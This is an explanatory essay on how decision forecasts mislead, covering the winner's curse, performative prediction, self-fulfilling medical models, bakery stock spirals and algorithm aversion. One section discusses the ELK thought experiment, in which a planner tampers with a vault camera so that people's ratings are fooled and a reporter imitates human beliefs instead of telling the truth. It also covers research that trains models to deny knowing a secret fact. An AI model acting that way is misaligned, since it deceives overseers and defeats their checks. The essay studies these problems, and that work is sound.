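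Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each forecast with a prior, which is a view, held before seeing the forecast, of what results are plausible. Suppose the true values of plans like these vary around a mean m with standard deviation t, and both the values and the errors are normally distributed. The corrected estimate is

m + (t² / (t² + s²)) × (V − m).

The fraction is the share of the forecast's distance from the mean that the adjusted estimate keeps. It is close to 1 when the errors are small compared with the real differences between plans, so the forecast barely changes. As the errors grow, the fraction falls toward 0 and the estimate moves toward the mean.

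Suppose flood-protection plans save 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The manager's forecast for a barrier, a familiar product, is 62, with a typical error of 5. The forecast for a new drainage system is 70, with a typical error of 20. The fraction is 100/125, or 0.8, for the barrier and 100/500, or 0.2, for the drainage system. The corrected estimates are therefore 59.6 for the barrier and 54 for the drainage system, so the manager should buy the barrier.

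The correction works because it gives the manager the average true value of plans that get forecasts like the one in hand. An unbiased forecast is right on average over all the forecasts that somebody might have made for one plan, but the manager has only one forecast for each plan. Since the corrected estimate already takes account of every forecast the manager has seen, using those forecasts to choose a plan adds no further bias.

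Ben-Haim points out that the difficulty is knowing where the probabilities come from. If the savings from flood-protection plans actually have a standard deviation of 40, the corrected estimate rises to 66 for the drains but only to about 62 for the barrier, so the drains have the higher estimate. The forecasts alone aren't enough to determine which standard deviation is right. Somebody has to know about floods, drains and depots, such as how much stock is on the ground floor and how similar systems have performed elsewhere.

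A manager who has seen many forecasts and few results will tend to get this correction wrong. Forecasts vary more than true values do because they also contain errors. Past forecasts of savings would have a standard deviation of about 22 for drainage systems and 11 for barriers, although the standard deviation of the real savings is 10 for both. If the manager uses those wider spreads as the prior, the estimated savings are 61 for the drains and 60 for the barrier, and the manager wrongly buys the drains. The correction therefore depends on learning from outcomes what is plausible, and people who plan mainly by reading forecasts may not have done so.

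Records of past forecasts and results would help, but titotal notes that organisations tend to have good records in areas where their errors are already small. The charity evaluator GiveWell makes no general correction for the curse, partly because of such difficulties, and argues that close scrutiny of its leading programmes already reduces the problem. It does discount some evidence heavily. For example, it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming children by 0.13, because the claim that deworming raises their later income rests almost entirely on follow-ups to a single experiment. Scrutiny should help, but titotal doubts that it is enough if one programme remains far more uncertain than another after equal scrutiny, because the more uncertain programme still has a better chance of ranking first by luck.

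Ben-Haim offers a method that needs no prior. The manager sets the lowest acceptable result and chooses the plan that could absorb the largest error and still reach it. If the depot must save at least 45, the barrier is safer, because it can fall short of its forecast by 3.4 times its typical error, while the drains can fall short by only 1.25 times theirs. If the depot must save 65, only the drains have a chance. This method is easier to use than a prior when the manager must reach a particular minimum, such as staying solvent. But it doesn't account for how likely an error of a given size is, so it can favour a plan because that plan withstands an error nobody should expect.

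### Predicting an outcome and predicting an effect

The calculations so far assume that each forecast predicts the right thing. But a model may accurately predict what will happen and still be no use for predicting what an action will change.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain the difference with two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only how likely rain is, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. An official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, which even a perfect weather forecast wouldn't show.

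Most decisions contain some of both. Let x be the action, y the outcome and π the payoff, which depends on both of them. The effect on the payoff of doing slightly more of x is

dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂y) × (∂y/∂x).

The term ∂π/∂x is the direct value of the action for a given outcome, such as how much drier an umbrella keeps its owner. That value depends on how much rain falls, so calculating it requires a prediction of y. The last factor, ∂y/∂x, is the effect of the action on the outcome, and calculating it requires knowledge of cause and effect. This factor is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't change the rainfall, whereas a rain dance has no direct value and is useful only if it causes rain.

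Moving the depot's stock upstairs is like taking the umbrella, because it doesn't affect the river. Digging a drainage channel is partly like the rain dance, because it is meant to change where the water goes. In a shop, ordering milk for tomorrow's expected customers is mostly an umbrella problem, while cutting the price is meant to change how many people buy it.

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that economists neglect umbrella problems, which machine learning suits well. Their main example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. The operation is painful and takes months to recover from, so patients who die soon afterwards benefit little. Of the patients they studied, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery. Among the tenth their model rated most at risk, the figure was 24%. They excluded deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them,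 which would have made the problem more than pure prediction. They estimate that giving the riskiest tenth's operations to lower-risk patients instead would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year, but would delay surgery for about 38,500 people who would have lived. The model can estimate both numbers, but whether the exchange is worth making depends on people's values.

A model that predicts outcomes accurately can still mislead a planner who uses it to judge the effect of an action. Depot managers tend to hire pumps when the water is already high, so depots with pumps may have lost more stock in past records than depots without them. A model trained on those records can use the presence of a pump to predict losses accurately. If planning software then uses the model to estimate losses without the pump, the predicted loss will fall, and the software will recommend sending the pump back.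 Checking the model against new records from the same depots wouldn't reveal the mistake, because managers would still be hiring pumps for the same reason.

One solution is to decide at random whether to hire pumps for a while and compare the results, but few managers would agree to that during a flood. Even with data from random decisions, another problem arises if the planner searches through enough plans.

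### When the search leaves the data

A model's average accuracy describes how it performs on the kinds of cases in its data. But a planner that searches for the best action picks the one with the highest prediction, and that prediction may be badly wrong because the data has few similar cases.

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) use a simple mathematical example to prove that a forecast with small typical errors can still recommend a plan that fails. A pump can illustrate the example. The faster the pump runs, the more stock it saves, up to 100 at 99% of full speed. Beyond that it overheats, and at full speed it saves nothing. An engineer tests it at random speeds and fits a straight line, starting from zero, to the results. The line is typically off by only about 6, because hardly any of the tests fall in the last 1%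 of the range. But the line keeps rising all the way to full speed, so the planner recommends full speed and predicts a saving of 99.5, when the actual saving is zero.

More tests at random speeds wouldn't help, because the best straight line through them would stay the same. Checking the plan with a second model fitted to separate data wouldn't help either, because that model would be another straight line with the same fault. A more flexible model could bend where the pump overheats. But designers have to restrain flexible models to keep them from fitting random noise, and the restraint matters most where data are scarce. Bastani and colleagues prove that this restraint can also produce large false gains, even when the data come from a randomised experiment.

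Bastani and colleagues then tried a realistic case, refugee resettlement. Agencies in several countries have used software to assign refugees to the places where a model predicts they are most likely to find work, and published estimates put the gain in employment at 22% to 75%. The researchers simulated 33,000 past refugees and 43 locations, and built the simulation so that no way of assigning people could raise the employment rate. When they applied the prediction and evaluation method from one of the published studies, they still estimated a gain of about 60%. Two other kinds of model also produced false gains, though smaller ones.

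This shows that the usual evaluation would have reported a large gain whether or not there was one, though it doesn't prove that the real programmes fail. A sounder method counts only the refugees whom chance had already sent to the place the software would have chosen, and gives more weight to those whose match was unlikely. This avoids guessing what would have happened elsewhere, but with 43 locations few refugees match, so the estimates are very noisy. One of the research teams has since used methods of this kind to argue that its published gains are real.

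The problem is common in research. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from 2015 to 2024 in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 calculated the improvement from a model's predictions, and 35 used the same model to choose the decision and to score it. Twenty-five defended the result by pointing to the model's accuracy. The survey covers only one journal, but a company does the same thing when it uses its planning software to estimate how much money the software's plans will save.

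Planners can reduce the risk of disappointment by ranking plans on a cautious estimate instead of the average one, or by penalising plans that differ greatly from what the organisation has done before. Both methods will sometimes reject an unfamiliar plan that would have worked.

### Plans that only look good

In all of these cases, somebody can eventually discover that the plan disappointed, such as when the pump burns out or the refugees don't find work. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have studied an extreme case in which the plan fails and the people judging it never find out.

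In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera and too many moving parts for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People rate some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a planner searches for the actions whose predicted video gets the best rating.

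Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. Some keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The videos look the same, so people rate them the same. Unlike the straight line for the pump, the forecast is accurate, because the camera will show exactly what was predicted. Shrinking the forecast toward a prior therefore wouldn't solve the problem, which is that people rate the video but the owner cares about the diamond.

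If a depot scores its planning software on the reading from a moisture sensor on the warehouse floor, a plan that moves the sensor to a high shelf will score very well, even if the floor stays damp.

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to add more sensors or send somebody to look, but they don't want to rely on this, because a capable enough planner might find actions that fool all of the sensors or interfere with the inspector. Their worry seems remote for a depot, where somebody can walk in and touch the boxes. It is more serious where nobody can inspect the result, or where an inspection would come too late.

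Another response is to avoid building planners that choose actions people can't understand. Christiano and colleagues reply that if such planners work well, somebody will have a strong incentive to build them. That is a good reason to study the problem, but it doesn't show that any particular organisation has to use such a planner.

To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Their own proposal is to train an extra component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on situations simple enough for them to know the answer, but the hope is that it will also answer truthfully in harder ones.

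It might not, because a reporter that outputs the predictor's information about the diamond would do just as well in training as one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Truthful reporter | Reporter that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
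| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The two differ only in the last case, where the trainers don't know the right answer and so can't correct a wrong one. If the trainers accidentally include such cases and mark them wrongly, they will reward the imitator. If they make no mistakes, training does not favor either kind of answer, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains.

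Christiano and colleagues count a method as a failure if they can describe any plausible situation in which it goes wrong, and critics can fairly object that this standard is very high. They also usually describe the predictor as a tidy network of probabilities, which no real AI system is. They reply that a method that works on messy systems should also work on a tidy one. Their approach is reasonable for somebody who wants a guarantee, but an engineer might accept a method that usually works. The thought experiment also doesn't show how often training would produce the imitator.

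The system may also have no answer to give. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a person's. If nothing inside the predictor corresponds to "the diamond is in the room", a truthful reporter has nothing to translate. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, acknowledge that AI systems may not have beliefs that people can interpret.

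Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 toward either solving the problem or explaining clearly why it is hard. Friedl and colleagues have explained part of the difficulty. They consider an AI system that reads weather reports containing temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Its developers have no measurements of sunshine, so they can't check its answers about sunshine. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct, because a system that predicts the evaluators' verdict can behave identically to an honest one throughout training. Honest systems may still be common in practice, and the theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings.

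There is some evidence that a model's internal workings contain useful information about whether a statement is true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises experiments in which language models could estimate whether their own answers were correct, and others in which researchers could use a model's internal signals to predict whether a statement was true, even when the model's text was misleading. The paper proposes training a model under many different qualities of oversight, then asking it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. But training never includes an ideal evaluator, so the method still depends on generalising from easy cases to hard ones.

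*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a method that needs no human-labelled answers and matches or exceeds human supervision on a range of tasks. This is encouraging, but the method can be compared with human supervision only on tasks that people can supervise, and the vault isn't one of them. The paper also cites earlier work finding that unsupervised methods often fail to find knowledge because they can pick up another prominent feature of the data instead.

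Researchers can test such methods properly only when they know what information is hidden in a model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a particular fact while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Many of the techniques the researchers tried helped an auditor guess the secret better than simple baselines did, and they released the models so that others could test new techniques. A single planted fact is probably much easier to find than something a predictor has inferred about a plan that nobody understands.

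## What can people learn from outcomes once forecasts drive the actions?

A bad forecast can go unnoticed because people act on it, and the action often changes or removes the outcome they would need to see in order to judge it. The psychologist Robin Hogarth, quoted by the education blogger Didau, compared weather forecasters with doctors. A meteorologist gets accurate feedback because her forecast doesn't affect the weather, whereas a doctor acts on a diagnosis and so affects the patient. Didau also retells the story of a physician who seemed to know by intuition which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't know that he should wash his hands, he gave them the disease he had predicted.

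### Warnings and refusals

The depot manager who moves stock upstairs is in the meteorologist's position, since the move doesn't affect the river. But suppose the depot has gates that divert the river into a field. Opening them costs 20, a flood costs 100, and the gates always work. A model gives ten warnings, and six floods would have followed if the gates had stayed shut. The manager opens the gates after every warning, which costs 200 and prevents 600 in damage. The log then contains ten warnings and no floods. A successor who knows only the log will think the warnings are worthless and leave the gates shut for the next ten, saving the 200 it costs to open them but losing 600 to floods.

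A forecast is self-defeating when people stop it from coming true by acting on it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then looks wrong in hindsight. A low case count could mean that the forecast was good and the measures worked, or that the forecast was bad and the measures were pointless. A government that can't tell which happened won't know what to do next time.

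When people refuse something because of a forecast, they often get no evidence of whether the forecast was right. A bank that turns down a borrower never learns whether the borrower would have repaid. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could happen with venovenous ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood of patients whose lungs are failing. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and its model puts stem-cell transplant patients below that. Those patients no longer get ECMO, more of them die, and their deaths seem to confirm the model. If the technology later improves enough that a fifth of them would survive with it, the hospital won't find out because it doesn't give them the treatment.

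If doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts death, the patient dies whether or not further treatment would have worked, so the forecast is self-fulfilling. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that such forecasts cause trouble even when they don't change the outcome. All of these patients may have died anyway, in which case the model did no harm, but the hospital can't learn that from their records.

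### Confidence without skill

Einhorn and Hogarth tried in 1978 to explain why people are so confident in judgments that research had shown to be poor. They argued that feedback is often one-sided, because people see what happens to the candidates they accept but rarely what would have happened to those they reject. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) lists three things that can then produce good results without good judgment: a high base rate of success, a low proportion of candidates selected, and the effect of being selected on the candidates themselves.

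Suppose 100 people apply for 20 jobs, and 70 of them would do the job well. A manager who can't tell them apart will hire 14 good workers on average. Training then brings three of the other six up to standard. The manager sees 17 of the 20 hires succeed, a rate of 85%, and concludes that the interviews work. The 80 rejected applicants would have done just as well with the same training, but the manager can't see this because they weren't hired. If the manager has a little ability to pick good workers, being choosier also raises the success rate, because the top five candidates will include a smaller share of failures than the top 20.

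Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of this process and found a wide range of conditions in which people could learn to be overconfident in poor judgment and stay that way. The model doesn't show how common those conditions are. Replacing the manager with software doesn't remove them if the software learns from the same personnel files, because those files don't show how the rejected applicants would have done.

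Hogarth later developed the idea with Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer in *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (2015). They separate the setting in which people acquire information from the one in which they use it. The two match closely in a kind environment but not in a wicked one. The hiring manager learns from the people who were hired and applies the lesson to all applicants. More experience in a wicked environment may only make people surer of the wrong lesson. Hogarth and his colleagues call a kind environment necessary for accurate inference, which doesn't rule out people learning badly in one.

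### How accurate forecasts can empty the shelves

A bakery makes one kind of loaf, and each day's demand is 80, 100 or 120, with equal chance. It starts by baking 100 a day. At the end of each month, software calculates average daily sales and sets the next month's stock to that number. This sounds sensible, but the bakery can't sell loaves it hasn't baked. With 100 on the shelf, it sells 80, 100 or 100, which averages 93.3. With 93.3 on the shelf, it sells 80, 93.3 or 93.3, which averages 88.9. For any stock S between 80 and 100, the next month's stock is

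(80 + 2S)/3,

so the distance from 80 shrinks by a third each month.

| Month | Stock per day | Average sales | Average error against sales | Average error against demand | Average unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 4.4 | 15.6 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 3.0 | 17.0 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 85.9 | 84.0 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Eventually | 80 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

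The forecast eventually matches recorded sales perfectly, but it gets steadily worse at predicting what customers wanted, and the bakery ends up failing to meet a fifth of its demand. The manager's sales report shows less waste and smaller errors every month, but it leaves out the customers who found an empty shelf.

Airlines can make a similar mistake, which Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt analysed mathematically in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (2006). An airline holds back some seats for passengers who book late and pay a high fare. Suppose 20 people on each flight would pay it if they had to, but five find a cheap ticket still on sale and buy that. The airline records 15 high-fare sales and holds back 15 seats on the next flight. That puts more cheap tickets on sale, so even fewer people pay the high fare. Cooper and colleagues trace the decline to the airline's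 wrong assumption that past high-fare sales measure demand, which ignores the effect of its own cheap tickets. Unlike the bakery, the airline may not turn anybody away, and it could lose money even when its planes are full.

Something like this may have happened at a real bakery business. Fahse and Schmitt (2023), in *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, a field study from the University of St. Gallen, analysed more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions over 69 months, covering the introduction of an AI sales forecast. Staff quickly came to rely on the system, and forecast errors fell. When staff overrode the system, they made the errors larger. But both forecasts and sales declined over time. Fahse and Schmitt attribute this to the system's goal of reducing error, and with it overproduction, which lowered the forecasts and, in turn, sales.

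The study is good evidence that forecast errors and sales can fall together in a real business, but weaker evidence about why. If customers had been leaving for a rival, an accurate forecast would have followed sales down, and both errors and sales would have looked much the same as they did. Sell-out times would help distinguish the explanations, because the bakeries should have sold out earlier and earlier in the day if low forecasts caused the decline, but not if customers were leaving. Comparing similar branches with and without the system would also help. Both explanations could be partly true, since customers who keep finding empty shelves may go elsewhere for good.

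The finding about overrides needs care for a related reason. Suppose the forecast is 80 loaves, a baker raises it to 100, and demand turns out to be 90. The shop sells 90, so the baker's number is off by 10. If the baker had left the forecast alone, the shop would have baked and sold only 80, and the error would have been zero. A company that scores forecasts against sales will count this override as a mistake, even though it led the shop to sell ten more loaves.

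Some overrides also reflect information the software lacks. Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, combined almost a million forecasting decisions at a Central European bakery chain with interviews, and found that workers overruled the forecasts deliberately, using local and sensory information. Workers also had motives that made little economic sense but mattered to them as bakers, so a deliberate override didn't necessarily help the business.

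### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes as far as to say that this happens whenever a prediction concerns people. That seems too broad, because a sales forecast that nobody reads doesn't change sales. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the idea a mathematical form. Let θ stand for the settings of a model, and z for an observation, such as a day's sales. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts z. Ordinary machine learning assumes that z comes from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction it comes from D(θ), the distribution that results when people use the model with settings θ. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

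PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model θ* is performatively stable if

θ* minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ*).

Retraining a stable model on the data that its use has produced gives the same model back. A performatively optimal model minimises PR(θ), and finding one requires taking into account how each possible model would change the data.

In the bakery, θ is the stock, z is the day's sales, and the loss can be the squared error, (z − θ)². The mean is the forecast with the lowest average squared error, so the stock is stable when it equals the average sales it produces. This is true of every stock from 0 to 80 loaves. A bakery that puts out 50 loaves will sell 50, and one that puts out none will sell none, with no forecast error in either case. Squared error can't be below zero, so all of these stocks are also performatively optimal. To rule out an empty shop,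 the loss has to include unmet demand, which the till doesn't record.

Perdomo and colleagues found that repeated retraining leads to a stable model when, roughly, the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In the bakery, cutting the stock by one loaf cuts average sales by two thirds of a loaf, so each cut is smaller than the last and the process settles. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any learning method will reach stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Because this covers a very broad class of methods, planners should not take stability as a sign that a model is good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape its own data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes, and raises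 the question of whether such predictors are valuable.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, in which a model reduces its error by finding patterns in people's behaviour, from steering, in which the model's use shifts people toward behaviour that is easier to predict. The bakery's errors fell through steering, though nobody intended it. The operator of a digital platform with many users might steer them on purpose.

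### When a harmful model stays accurate

Hospitals often check a predictive model after introducing it by measuring its AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who didn't, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's AUC can stay the same or rise while its use harms patients.

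The paper's main example is a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose it are the ones it helped, while the hospital continues to treat patients who don't benefit.

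In an invented example, the slow-growing and fast-growing groups have 100 patients each. When everybody gets radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survive six months. Under the new policy, the slow-growing group still has 60 survivors, but the fast-growing group has 20. The model's AUC rises, meaning it separates survivors from non-survivors better, because 20 more of the patients forecast to do badly have died. A drug that prevents heart attacks can have the opposite effect. If doctors start giving it to high-risk patients and it halves their heart attacks, their outcomes become harder to tell apart from those of low-risk patients.

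| Outcome | Group whose treatment changes | Other group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, radiotherapy withdrawn | 40% → 20% | 60% → 60% | 0.60 → 0.71 |
| Heart attack, drug introduced | 30% → 15% | 10% → 10% | 0.66 → 0.56 |

A hospital that kept models with a rising AUC and dropped those with a falling one would get both decisions wrong.

Calibration, meaning how closely a model's probabilities match what happens, is a better check in these examples. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for the fast-growing group, but only 20% survived. That should raise concern, though the hospital would see the same shortfall if sicker patients had started to arrive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference.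 A model that improves care therefore can't stay calibrated for the patients it helps.

The proofs assume that the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody, that the model divides patients into only two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, somebody who knows the old policy and whether the predicted outcome is a good one can tell from the direction of the change in AUC whether the model did harm. Real hospitals are more complicated than these assumptions allow. In the researchers' simulations, some harmful models had a stable or rising AUC even without extreme treatment effects, but the simulations don't show how many such models are in use.

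### Randomised exceptions

The bakery can recover some of its lost evidence without changing what it does. In *From stockouts to happy customers*, a 2025 PyCon DE talk on retail forecasting, the speaker singles out stock-outs as a problem forecasters have to correct for, because they limit recorded demand. If the last loaf sells at two o'clock, the bakery can use sales before then to roughly estimate how many more it could have sold, but it has to make assumptions about the customers who would have come later. Once stock has fallen to 80 and the shelf empties every day, the sales totals alone can't show whether demand ever reaches 120.

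A bakery that sells out has to bake more loaves to find out how many it could have sold. Suppose a loaf costs 1 to make and sells for 2, and the bakery throws away what it doesn't sell. Baking 100 a day earns 86.7 on average, while baking either 80 or 120 earns 80. If the bakery bakes 120 on one randomly chosen day in ten and 100 on the rest, it sees the full demand on those days and earns an average of 0.67 a day less than if it always baked 100. If it drifts down to baking 80, it loses 6.7 a day, ten times as much. The days should be random because a manager who chose them would probably pick busy Saturdays and then overestimate demand for the rest of the week.

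Selection decisions allow the same approach. *Belief in the unstructured interview* reports that in 1979 the Texas legislature required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students, after the school had already rejected them, largely because of their interviews. By the end of medical school and one postgraduate year, they had done about as well as the students originally accepted, as measured by academic and clinical performance, honours and dropout rates. This was not a planned experiment, and a group of 50 may be too small to reveal a modest difference. Still, it gave the school evidence about its interviews that it could not have obtained by following only the applicants it had chosen.

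For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a random selection of doctors access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. This measures whether using the model helps, which is what the hospital needs to know. Comparing results before and after the model's introduction is cheaper, but other policies may have changed in the meantime.

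Exceptions do much more harm when the stakes are high. If the hospital gave ECMO to 50 patients whom its rule excludes and ten survived, the true survival rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33%, which is just enough to suggest that the 10% rule is wrong for them. But if machines are scarce, treating those 50 patients means that others go without. Suppose the others would have had a 60% chance of surviving with ECMO and none without it, and the excluded patients' chance really is only 10%. Then the experiment would lead to about 25 more deaths. Offering only spare machines by lottery would be far easier to defend. So would limiting the lottery to patients close to the threshold, where the forecast gives little reason to prefer one to another, but the hospital would then learn little about patients far below it. Patients would also have to consent, and some would refuse. The method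 won't work for rare disasters, because no official would leave a randomly chosen town without a hurricane warning, and a depot might wait decades for enough floods.

### Cases held back from the model

An organisation can instead keep some decisions away from the model. A retailer might leave a tenth of its shops on the old ordering method to get a running comparison and data that the model hasn't influenced. If the model is better, customers of those shops get worse service while the comparison lasts, and a similar comparison in a hospital could lead to avoidable deaths. Shops whose managers order by hand also sell out, so their sales records can understate demand just as badly.

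*Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a 2026 paper on decisions to stop treatment, suggests that developers use existing cases, giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced and looking for patients whose doctors had no AI prediction or treated them despite a poor one. This puts nobody at extra risk, but it leaves less data. Doctors who go against a forecast may also have had a good reason, such as a patient who looked much stronger than expected from the numbers. A model trained on those patients would overestimate other patients' chances.

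### Recorded reasons

Some of these problems are less serious if people write down what they did and why. Someone learning from past cases would interpret "treated because the family insisted" very differently from "treated because she was walking around the ward". At the depot, a note that the manager opened the gates at six o'clock would keep a successor from mistaking ten quiet nights for ten false alarms.

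Writing down reasons takes time. At one minute per explanation, the forecasters at the British retailer that Fildes and Goodwin studied would have spent nearly 35 hours a week explaining their changes to forecasts. A company could ask for reasons only for large changes, or for a random sample. People who expect blame may also write whatever is easiest to defend, and a hospital's lawyers may prefer that staff write nothing. Even an honest explanation doesn't show what would have happened if people had acted differently. A manager who opened a river's gates needs a gauge upstream of them to learn whether the river would have flooded with the gates shut.

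## Why do people trust forecasts too little or too much?

Planners who see how a forecast turned out can still draw the wrong lesson from it. After one bad miss, some stop using a forecast that is still more accurate than their own judgment, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Others follow a forecast without checking it against anything else, which is called automation bias. The same person can make both mistakes. The depot manager might ignore flood forecasts for a year after a false alarm, then get a better system and, after two years of good forecasts, stop looking at the river gauge.

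### Giving up on a forecast after an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as a business school's admissions officer and predict how past students had ranked in their class from details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Before the main task, some people made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they had done, some saw how the model had done, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

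The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and people's by 27, so choosing the model would have earned people an average of $1.78 instead of $1.38. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Seeing their own, larger errors didn't similarly discourage people from choosing their own forecasts.

Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked US states by number of airline passengers, although people's errors were almost twice the model's. They also found it when people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results had seen the model forecast more accurately. In three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, even these people were clearly less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform.

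Some loss of confidence was justified. In the largest study, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it could manage about six. Those who had seen its results expected about 15, which was still far too high. They went wrong when choosing between the model and a human forecaster. People who had seen both the model's results and their own put its average error at 6.5 ranks and theirs at 8.3, so as a group they still thought the model was better. But most people who were equally confident in the two chose the human, and those who had seen the model err were especially likely to do so.

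The participants, mostly students and online workers, had at most a few dollars at stake and saw only 10 or 15 results. A planner who sees hundreds of errors a year might learn not to overreact to a single one.

People have other reasons for avoiding algorithms besides forgiving their errors less readily than human ones. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists four: a wish to stay in control, moral or emotional unease, a belief that certain experts know things an algorithm can't, and ignorance of why algorithms do well. A record of the forecast's accuracy might persuade someone who doesn't know how good it is, but it won't do much to persuade someone who wants to make the decision themselves. The belief about experts is sometimes correct, as it was for the car-parts merchants who knew about new products.

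### Preferring advice from an algorithm

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore, in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looked like the opposite result. They asked people for an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise. They then measured how far people moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

In the first experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could change their guess. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Everybody received the same advice, 163 pounds, and the man weighed 164.

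The results were similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people, so participants who wanted to be accurate should have moved their own estimates almost all the way to it. On average, participants moved theirs about a third of the way.

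### What reconciles the two findings

The studies differ most in the feedback participants received. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 studies, participants who hadn't seen the model's results either preferred it to the human or were about evenly split. *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* (Harvey and De Baets, 2024) describes the same reversal in earlier research: people preferred algorithms until they saw outcomes, then preferred human judgment. Studies of time series, such as monthly sales, had seemed to show the opposite, but they measured how far people moved toward advice. When Harvey and De Baets asked people to choose between two forecasts instead, the disagreement disappeared. They also found that showing people how accurate each kind of forecast was could cancel the effect of feedback.

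People are also less likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without feedback and varied only the alternative to the algorithm. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Some apparent distrust of machines is therefore overconfidence, which would also lead people to ignore a colleague.

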